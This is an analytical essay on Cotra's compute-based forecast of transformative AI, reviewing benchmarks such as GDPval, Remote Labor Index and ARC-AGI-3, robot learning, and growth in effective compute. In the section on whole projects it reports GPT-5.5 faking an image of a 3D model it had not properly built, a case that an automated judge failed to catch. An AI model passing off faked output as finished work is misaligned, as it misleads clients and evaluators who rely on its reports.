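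A specialised model has since set a new record. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA fine-tuned two of its models on 22,000 past contest problems. A version of the larger model scored 535.4 points on the IOI 2026 problems in an unofficial run under the contestants' time limits, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

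Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 contest from 21.7% to 48.5%, with one attempt at each problem. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion for each token, but after tuning it scored slightly above an untuned NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters (45.5%). Nearly all of the gain came from imitating 1.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a generic model. Reinforcement learning added less than two points. The tuned model still scored below DeepSeek-V4-Flash (55.3%) and well below GLM 5.2, another generic model (66.0%).

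NVIDIA also returned to a hand-built strategy, in which the model writes up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their scores to write better ones. Five rounds of this raised the larger model's score on the 2025 problems from 304 to 502. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already reached the gold threshold on those problems by applying a similar procedure to a generic OpenAI model. Ficek and colleagues didn't try their procedure on the leading generic models of 2026, so their results don't show that fine-tuning would still give an advantage if those models used it too.

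### Small models for narrow office tasks

Small specialised models are most useful for work that a company repeats thousands of times in the same form. One example is relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a text are connected, such as who works for which company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for this task. The model averaged 0.821 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger models received a list of the possible relations but no worked examples, so they may simply have classified borderline cases differently.

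Lawyers do a similar task when they pull dates, parties and other terms out of contracts. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested a small legal model against five leading generic systems on 24 public contracts. The small model was competitive on accuracy and cost 78% to 97% less to run. The sample is small, and Lincoln and colleagues work for the company that makes the model.

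A specialised model can also be useless at part of its job despite a high accuracy score. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reviewed transcripts at 46% to 76% lower cost than generic models. On one item, it marked all 53 test transcripts "Pass", which made it 90.6% accurate even though it missed all five failures. The developers expected to fix this by adding artificial training examples, because adding 20 to a training set of about 220 had eliminated the errors on another item.

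This is cheap fine-tuning of the kind the short-horizon hypothesis predicts, although the tasks are much narrower than jobs. Fine-tuning also isn't always worthwhile. At 10,000 transcripts a day, the transcript model saved $3,480 a month compared with GPT-4o, or about one cent per transcript. A firm with a few hundred transcripts a day would save around $100 a month, which wouldn't pay for an engineer to maintain the model.

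### Generic models across many occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test, built at OpenAI, of how far one model can get across many occupations. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

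*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 whole freelance projects, collected mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
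|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical results | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best later score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The GDPval scores count ties as well as wins. The newest GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and the newest scores on the freelance projects come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's score as 16.1% in July, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard now lists 15.8%.

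GPT-5.5 does as well as a professional on most GDPval tasks but fails about 15 out of 16 freelance projects. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suggest the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suits language models. The freelance projects had to produce something an evaluator could see or hear, so many of them involve animation, architecture or product design, and models are generally weaker at those. Missing information can't be the main reason for the difference, because both tests supply everything the model needs.

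Project length probably isn't the main reason either. Models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as projects get longer, unlike their results on METR's programming tasks. An AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it still can't reliably transcribe a piece of music. On GDPval, however, models did worse on longer tasks in 2025.

Whole projects also have more places where one fault can spoil the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the models' early submissions were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One video was eight seconds long instead of eight minutes. The newer models make fewer crude mistakes, but Fable 5's engagement ring design still had prongs that no professional would have submitted. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model that it hadn't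 built properly.

Some of the improvement since 2025 came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the new models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI to criticise each draft. It allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Since the models and the conditions changed together, the scores don't show how much each contributed.

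For models after GPT-5.5, published GDPval results mostly compare models with each other. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol is 254 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.5, which by the usual formula means a judge would prefer Sol's work about four times out of five. Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November 2026. These ratings show that models are still improving, but they don't include human work, so they don't show how the newest models compare with professionals.

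These models have had some job training too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's gains in office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". The model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep work in business software, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. OpenAI doesn't disclose what that training covered or cost. The results therefore show that one model can do many kinds of work, but not that it learned to do so from pre-training alone.

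### From a finished task to a finished job

A model that wins most comparisons may still save less time than its score suggests, because somebody has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect for GPT-5. A professional needed 404 minutes for the average task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each result and had to do the task again if the model's version wasn't better, which happened 61% of the time. The expected time was

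4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the expert accepts ties and the model succeeds 84.9% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, the total falls to about 175 minutes, well over half of it spent on checking. The calculation also leaves out the damage from mistakes the reviewer misses. When experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer.

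AI can't yet replace humans in checking the harder projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge's results then put GPT-5.5's completion rate on the freelance projects at 17.9%, nearly three times the true figure. To detect the faked bathroom picture, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the same skills the models lack when they do the projects.

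Companies already use generic models within these limits. OpenAI's finance team used one to help review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. Its communications team built a system that handles low-risk requests for speakers automatically and sends the others to a person. In both examples, which come from OpenAI itself, the model took over only part of a job.

### Can a generic model learn physical work?

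Neither test includes physical work, so neither can show whether a generic model could learn to be a cook or an electrician. For physical work, the closest equivalent to a language model is a robot foundation model, a generic model trained on recordings of robots doing many tasks. Developers usually teach it a new task by having a person steer the robot through the task repeatedly, then fine-tuning the model on these demonstrations.

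Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained its first such model, π0, on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. When the company released the model openly in February 2025, it reported that 1 to 20 hours of demonstrations were enough to teach π0 a variety of new tasks. The hardest tasks in the company's original experiments had needed 100 hours or more.

Google DeepMind found a similar range with Gemini Robotics in March 2025. On seven of eight short tasks, at most 100 demonstrations raised the success rate above 70%. Recording them took between 15 minutes and an hour. For longer tasks that required more dexterity, such as folding an origami fox or packing a lunch box, the company used 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per task. At two minutes per demonstration, that would be 67 to 167 hours. The fine-tuned models succeeded at these longer tasks 79% of the time on average.

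These amounts are small compared with 10,000 hours of earlier training, and a developer has to collect them only once to train all robots of the same kind. If an electrician's job consisted of 200 manual tasks and each took 20 hours to demonstrate, one person could record them all in about two years. Reliability is a bigger obstacle. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the sequence only about 35% of the time, and a mistake with wiring can start a fire.

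Practice can make robots more reliable. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a newer model, π*0.6, on its own attempts and on corrections from human operators, using a method based on reinforcement learning. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time at making espresso and assembling boxes, but did not reach that rate when folding a wide variety of laundry. That may be reliable enough for making coffee in an office, where somebody can step in, but a factory would normally expect far fewer failures.

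Robots also have to cope with unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence trained another model, π0.5, on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, together with other robot data and material from the web. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, and did nearly as well there as a model trained in those homes. This is encouraging for the short-horizon hypothesis, because varied training in many places largely replaced separate training for each one. But the robot still made mistakes, and chores like putting dishes in a sink are far simpler than plumbing repairs.

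### Which failures could more training fix?

A model that fails at a job may need something other than more training. One way to check is to supply what else might be missing and see whether the same model succeeds. Patwardhan and colleagues did the reverse with GPT-5. They cut the instructions for GDPval tasks to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and in particular struggled to work out the context for itself.

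Some of the missing context was knowledge that general training cannot supply, such as which of two spreadsheets a particular manager trusts. But a model can learn to look for such information or ask about it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the result, and continues with the rest of the work while it waits. Training can therefore reduce failures caused by missing context, if someone at the company knows the answer and the model can reach them.

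Clearer instructions alone can correct faults that look like a lack of skill. GPT-5 often put black squares in its PDF files and made serious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn each page into an image and inspect it before submitting the work. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. GPT-5 could already inspect its pages but had rarely done so. Fixing the remaining errors might require more training.

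Access to software is a more practical obstacle. In the Remote Labor Index, models work on Linux computers that can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they have to use free alternatives. A freelancer under the same restriction might also do worse. Giving models the missing programs would fix this without any training, although a model that has never practised with Photoshop might then need some.

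In other cases the model has the skill but its developer won't let customers use it. Claude Fable 5 refused most of the questions in a test of genetics research because Anthropic restricts its answers on advanced biology, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. GPT-6 Astra can turn software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI blocked the public version from doing so at launch. The law can also limit how a model's skills are used. In most places only a licensed clinician may prescribe medicine, so even a model with perfect judgement would need one to sign the prescription. Better test results might persuade a regulator to change that rule.

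Both tests leave out most of the work where these obstacles are greatest. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on private data, company software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with clients, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A generic model could therefore get a perfect score on both and still be unable to manage a construction project.

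## Can a trained model learn new skills on the job?

A new construction manager spends the first few months learning which subcontractors turn up on time and which reports the client reads, details that no developer could have put in a training set. Cotra thought in 2020 that a transformative model would have to learn such things about as quickly as a person does. If so, cheap fine-tuning before the model starts work isn't enough. The best models of late 2026 can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person. They do it by remembering and taking notes, without any change to their parameters, but there is little evidence yet that this works for a job that takes months to learn.

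### Cotra's video-game test

Cotra's test case was a model that could learn a new video game as fast as a person. She estimated that training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million. For a network of 3 billion parameters, her formula gives about 65 billion data points. Each data point is an hour of play, so training would require more than 7 million years of play.

By 2022, she still hadn't seen a model do this, and she still didn't think that picking up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt counted. She wanted to see somebody use many rounds of back-and-forth to teach a model a skill it definitely lacked.

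Some people pointed instead to EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play on each. Cotra replied that the network had spent those hours learning how the game behaves, for example that the paddle moves left and right and that touching an enemy is fatal. A search program used this knowledge to choose the moves. She guessed that a person would work out the same facts in 15 to 60 seconds, which would make EfficientZero at least 120 times slower. She would have been impressed by a model that had trained on various games and could then play a new one decently after a few hours.

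### A test made of unfamiliar games

The closest thing to that experiment is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine things the player has already learned.

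The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and each has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The designers judged two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for a million moves to make sure nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

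A model's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with people. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game and no practice. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. A score of 100% means, roughly, that the model finished every game at least as efficiently as those players.

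ARC Prize advertises the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. But on the 25 public games, people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one of the games finished it, while only two of the 14 who played another did.

### From under 1% to 100%

Leading models scored below 1% when the ARC-AGI-3 games came out. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* shows scores then rising to 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%.

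These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and summarises old material when the record gets too long. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other models' scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

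| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness used at the time threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth. The company estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

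Memory seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best score with the standard harness. Different memory settings make it harder to compare models from different companies. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that he accepts this as long as developers report the settings and the cost. The adapter probably makes the comparison with people fairer, since a human player can remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

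With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected even a model that could solve the games to need much more exploration than a person. GPT-6 Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game, it wrote down the position of every control and the order in which to lengthen and shorten a set of coloured bars.

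Cheaper models mostly can't do this. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55% on the games, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. Inkling 2 Small did solve 81.7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which nothing moves and all the examples are visible from the start.

### Did short training produce this ability?

The leading models have now done most of what Cotra asked for in 2022, but with shorter games. The designers wanted people to be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes, and most games take only a few minutes. Testers got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, and the average of ten minutes per game is within Cotra's short range, which ends at about 17 subjective minutes. A model could become very good at learning over ten minutes without getting any better at learning over ten weeks. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules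 and definite goals, which real work often lacks.

Some examples come from longer games. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has finished *Pokémon FireRed* and the first stages of *Baba Is You*, the puzzle game Cotra once suggested for an experiment on horizon length. It also beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, people have written a lot about *Pokémon* and the original *Slay the Spire*, so the model didn't have to learn everything from scratch.

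It's hard to say whether the ability took more or less computation to train than Cotra predicted. By the Mechanize founders' figures, pre-training a leading model in 2025 took about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 30 times her estimate for the video-game model. But her estimate was for a very small network. Her formula gives about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a network with 100 billion parameters and the same ratio of operations to parameters, about 20 times as much as the 2025 run. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's size or how much computation its training took, and it also used that computation to teach the model many other things.

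Knowing what the models practised on would be more informative. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct code number for each colour, though nobody had given it the code. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, and repeat this millions of times.

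If OpenAI did something similar with games before releasing GPT-6, the model gained the ability in much the way Cotra expected, by practising learning itself. That would support her side of the argument, though with a horizon of minutes instead of months. If the ability came from text, code and ordinary office tasks, it would be some of the best evidence so far for the short-horizon hypothesis, because generic training would have produced, at almost no extra cost, a skill that seemed to need its own expensive training. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which happened.

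### Notes or new parameters?

A model can learn during use by writing things down or by changing its parameters. So far, writing things down has worked better on the ARC-AGI games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. The system tests each guess about a game's rules with a few moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available after the earlier moves have dropped out of the model's context. It scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard without training any parameters on the test games.

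ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists many other approaches, with scores on the public games that the developers report themselves.

| System | What it carries forward | Score | Cost | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | A file of confirmed facts | 43.9% | $1,406 | April |
| Vision – Continual Learning v1 | Updated parameters | 63.1% | $4,788 | May |
| baseline1 | A Python simulation of the game, which it checks and then uses to plan | 99.0% | $400 | July |
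| Retrodict | A log of every frame, which any new guess about the rules has to fit | 99.9% | $654 | July |

The July systems had newer models to build on, so the table can't show how much of their lead comes from the method. The only system here that updates its parameters beat TELL, which came out a month earlier and kept a simple memory file. The best results came from systems that could check their ideas against an exact record. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition with a related idea. Their method gives a model a complete history of its observations and actions and lets it search that history with code.

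Changing the parameters used to be the better method, at least for static puzzles. The breakthrough in ARC Prize's 2024 competition was test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. It reached 53.5% on the first ARC test. The winning team in 2025 combined it with artificial practice puzzles and a model of only 4 billion parameters, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, Frieder's system scored 87.22% on a public leaderboard for the same test by having agents write small programs, try them out and revise them. Updating parameters may be most useful for models that can't yet reason well enough to use their own notes.

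If a model can pick up a skill from notes, it doesn't need fine-tuning for that skill, so the cost of fine-tuning hardly matters. The employer pays for the extra text the model reads and writes, and can give a useful memory file to every other copy of the model. The short-horizon hypothesis then depends on what training is needed to produce a generic model that learns this well.

### Patel's argument about employees

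Drawing on his attempts to use models to help produce his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, more than for their raw intelligence. A user can rewrite a model's instructions, he argued, but can't give it the kind of feedback that makes an employee better over six months. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one. However good the notes became, no student could play well at the first attempt just from reading them.

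He accepted that models learn within a session. But they lose what they learned when the session ends, and he doubted that a written summary could preserve it outside fields like software engineering. He therefore thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, models would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken part of this argument, because summaries and notes preserved enough for a model to master a new game. But the rules of a puzzle game are much easier to write down than a client's taste or a musician's technique. A job would also involve far more to remember. Someone reading at a normal speed for eight hours would get through about 100,000 words, or perhaps 130,000 tokens. OpenAI's version of the harness had room for 175,000 tokens, so it would fill up early on the second day. Even a million tokens would last only about a week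 and a half. A model would have to cut the record of six months' work to about a hundredth of its length to fit it into 175,000 tokens. People also forget most of what they read at work, so a model might manage with that little, but it would have to keep the parts that matter.

Models that succeed at the games still aren't satisfactory employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. This fits Patel's view, but a model can fail at office work for reasons unrelated to slow learning.

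Instead of relying on a model to learn on the job, an employer could also fine-tune it every month on that month's records. Cheap fine-tuning would help most here, and the computing for one firm's adapter is already cheap. Practice is much harder to get. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model learned from a single mathematics problem, but only by attempting it about 1.9 million times. A model can't try out approaches on the same client anywhere near that often.

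Monthly retraining makes more sense for skills that many employers need. If 10,000 copies of a model each deal with one late subcontractor a month, the developer has 10,000 examples to train the next version on, provided the employers agree to share them. Monthly updates would still be too slow for news such as a supplier's bankruptcy, but a note would be enough for that. Employers might use notes for facts and recent events, and leave developers to improve the underlying skills.

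**Transformative AI without on-the-job learning.** Cotra answered in 2022 that models might transform the economy by speeding up AI research, without first learning the way people do. Mathematics is also important work that needs little on-the-job learning. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The problem statement is public and complete, so nobody has to spend months at a particular firm to understand it.

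This is a reasonable answer to the question of when AI might transform the economy, but it gives less support to the claim that a generic model can be cheaply fine-tuned for almost any job. The construction manager's knowledge of the subcontractors goes out of date within a few years and is of little use to any other firm, so a model that replaces the manager has to keep learning about them for as long as it does the job.

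## How has the forecast fared since 2020?

In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, though the short-horizon hypothesis alone implied considerably earlier dates. In November 2026, she wrote that a simple extrapolation pointed to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Her 2020 median now looks much too late, mainly because researchers improved training methods faster than she assumed. AI has begun to speed up AI research, as she predicted in 2022, but the economy isn't growing anywhere near ten times as fast.

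### The dates each horizon implied

Cotra's method compares the computation needed to train a transformative model with the largest training run a company can afford. In her central scenario, spending on the largest run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of American GDP. The price of computing halves every two and a half years. Better methods halve the computation needed every three years if horizons are short and every two years if they are longer, up to a limit.

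With those values, the short-horizon estimate of 10³¹ FLOP becomes affordable around 2036, the medium-horizon estimate in about 2044 and the long-horizon estimate in about 2063. The lower figure for GPT-N, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, becomes affordable in about 2031. Someone who was sure of the short-horizon hypothesis in 2020 could therefore have used Cotra's assumptions to predict transformative AI in the first half of the 2030s. The combined forecast gave only a 15% chance by 2036 in large part because she also gave weight to longer horizons.

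In 2022, Cotra raised that chance to 35% and moved her median to about 2040, largely because she had lowered her bar for a transformative model. A reader noticed that her probabilities rose by almost four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one a year in the 2040s. She replied that the chance was highest while spending was growing quickly, and that this growth would be hard to sustain once companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on training, perhaps in the 2040s or 2050s. OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026 is already in that range, at $19 billion, though it covers experiments as well as training.

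In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden made an early attempt to date the short-horizon case without comparing models to the brain. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he plotted how scores on the language tests used for GPT-3 rose as prediction error fell, then used scaling laws to estimate the computation needed for near-perfect scores. He thought it would take at least 1,000 times as much as GPT-3, and more likely than not 100,000 to a million times as much if developers only made the same kind of model bigger. The higher range would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He expected better software and cheaper hardware to bring this down to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

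That was too cautious for at least some of the tests. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage. People score about 95.6%. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 100 times as much as GPT-3's. But questions like these take a person seconds, so Finnveden's method could be much better at predicting when models will succeed at short tasks than when they will succeed in a job.

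### Why Cotra's date was too late

In a 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. The forecast implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of about 10.7. Alexander takes these numbers from John Crox, who in 2025 checked an updated version of Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI.

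The 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute combines a 3.6-fold increase in raw computing with a 3.0-fold increase in the efficiency of training methods. (Cotra's forecast for yearly growth in effective compute was also 3.6-fold, by coincidence.) She had assumed that efficiency would grow only about 1.3-fold a year, which leaves about 2.8-fold for raw computing. So she was fairly close on chips and budgets but far off on algorithms, which account for about three-quarters of the yearly gap on a logarithmic scale. After six years of compounding, effective compute was roughly 700 times as high as she had expected.

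Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image-recognition networks. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early network called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can tune their methods directly to a standard image test, but couldn't yet do that for a model that didn't exist. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

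She also used a single value for each of several growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued in 2022 that this made the model overconfident, and predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Alexander reports that the original forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. When Crox put the measured growth rates into the updated model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

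### How close are the largest models to 10³¹?

Developers of the leading models rarely publish how much computation they use. If raw computation for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.6 each year since GPT-3, it is about 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026. An outside estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, based on the company's supply of chips, is about the same. Both figures are about one ten-thousandth of the short-horizon estimate.

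The gap is much smaller after adjusting for better methods. Tripling efficiency each year for a little over six years improves it about 1,000-fold, so a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to a 10³⁰ FLOP run with 2020 methods. The table compares this with Cotra's estimates and projects the 10.7-fold growth forward.

| Estimate | FLOP with 2020 methods | Compared with the largest runs of 2026, adjusted for better methods | When effective compute reaches it |
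|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-N, lower figure | 3 × 10²⁹ | About a third as much | Mid-2026 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 10 times as much | Late 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30,000 times as much | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 100 million times as much | 2034 |

The adjustment is very rough. If methods had improved only twofold each year, the largest runs would be equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and if fourfold, about 6 × 10³⁰. Gains in predicting text may not carry over equally to everything a transformative model has to do. The last two dates also assume that companies can keep multiplying their raw computing power by 3.6 every year into the 2030s, which would soon take more money and electricity than anyone has committed.

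Even so, the short-horizon hypothesis will soon be much easier to test. If effective compute passes 10³¹ FLOP and models still can't transform the economy, the case for longer horizons will be stronger, though Cotra's range allows for the short-horizon figure being 10 or 100 times too low. Effective compute has probably already passed the lower GPT-N figure, and the leading models can do much more than GPT-3 but haven't met Cotra's standard.

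Alexander concludes that the choice of horizon hardly affects the forecast. The highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as Cotra's weighted average. He adds that algorithmic progress compounds every year, so it outweighs the differences between the estimates.

This is reasonable only if growth stays fast and the date is the only question. The short and long estimates differ by a factor of 10 million. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it covers that gap in about seven years, but under Cotra's original assumptions it would have taken more than 25. Faster growth also makes the arrival date weaker evidence about the horizon. Transformative AI in 2031 could mean that training needed a medium horizon, or that a short one was enough and developers took a few extra years to collect the right data.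 Researchers would need to know what the model was trained on to tell which had happened.

### Objections to the whole method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the approach altogether in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses doesn't indicate how much a machine needs, because the two work differently. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. A steady rate of improvement describes that kind of change poorly. Alexander compared it to the aeroplane, which no one could have built at any price in 1900 but which was routine by 1920.

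Yudkowsky thought this was a reason to expect AI sooner. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, and if existing methods worked quickly, no new ones would be needed. Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right about the date but that the new approach hasn't appeared. Developers are still scaling up neural networks, and progress has mostly followed measurable trends. The main exception is a faster rise in the length of tasks models can complete, which began around 2024 when models started reasoning at length before answering. Alexander considers this too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. It matters more for the short-horizon hypothesis, because developers trained those models with much more reinforcement learning.

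Yudkowsky has since made a simpler objection. Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing each value with one he found more plausible, and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people are probably choosing values to fit a date they already believe. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his mind about the date. Both can be true, and a model this flexible is weak evidence for any particular year. But it did specify quantities that people could later measure, which is how Crox and Alexander found the mistake about algorithms, though nobody has been able to check the horizon this way.

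The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's result depends mostly on the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper for decades, so that even repeating all of evolution eventually becomes affordable. Cheaper chips turned out to matter less than this argument suggests, but nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition.

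Holden Karnofsky accepted many of these weaknesses in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks, and that computation wasn't the only obstacle. He valued the method because it showed which forecasts would be hard to defend. He argued that by 2060, companies could probably afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on very long tasks, so it would be mildly surprising if none of their attempts had worked.

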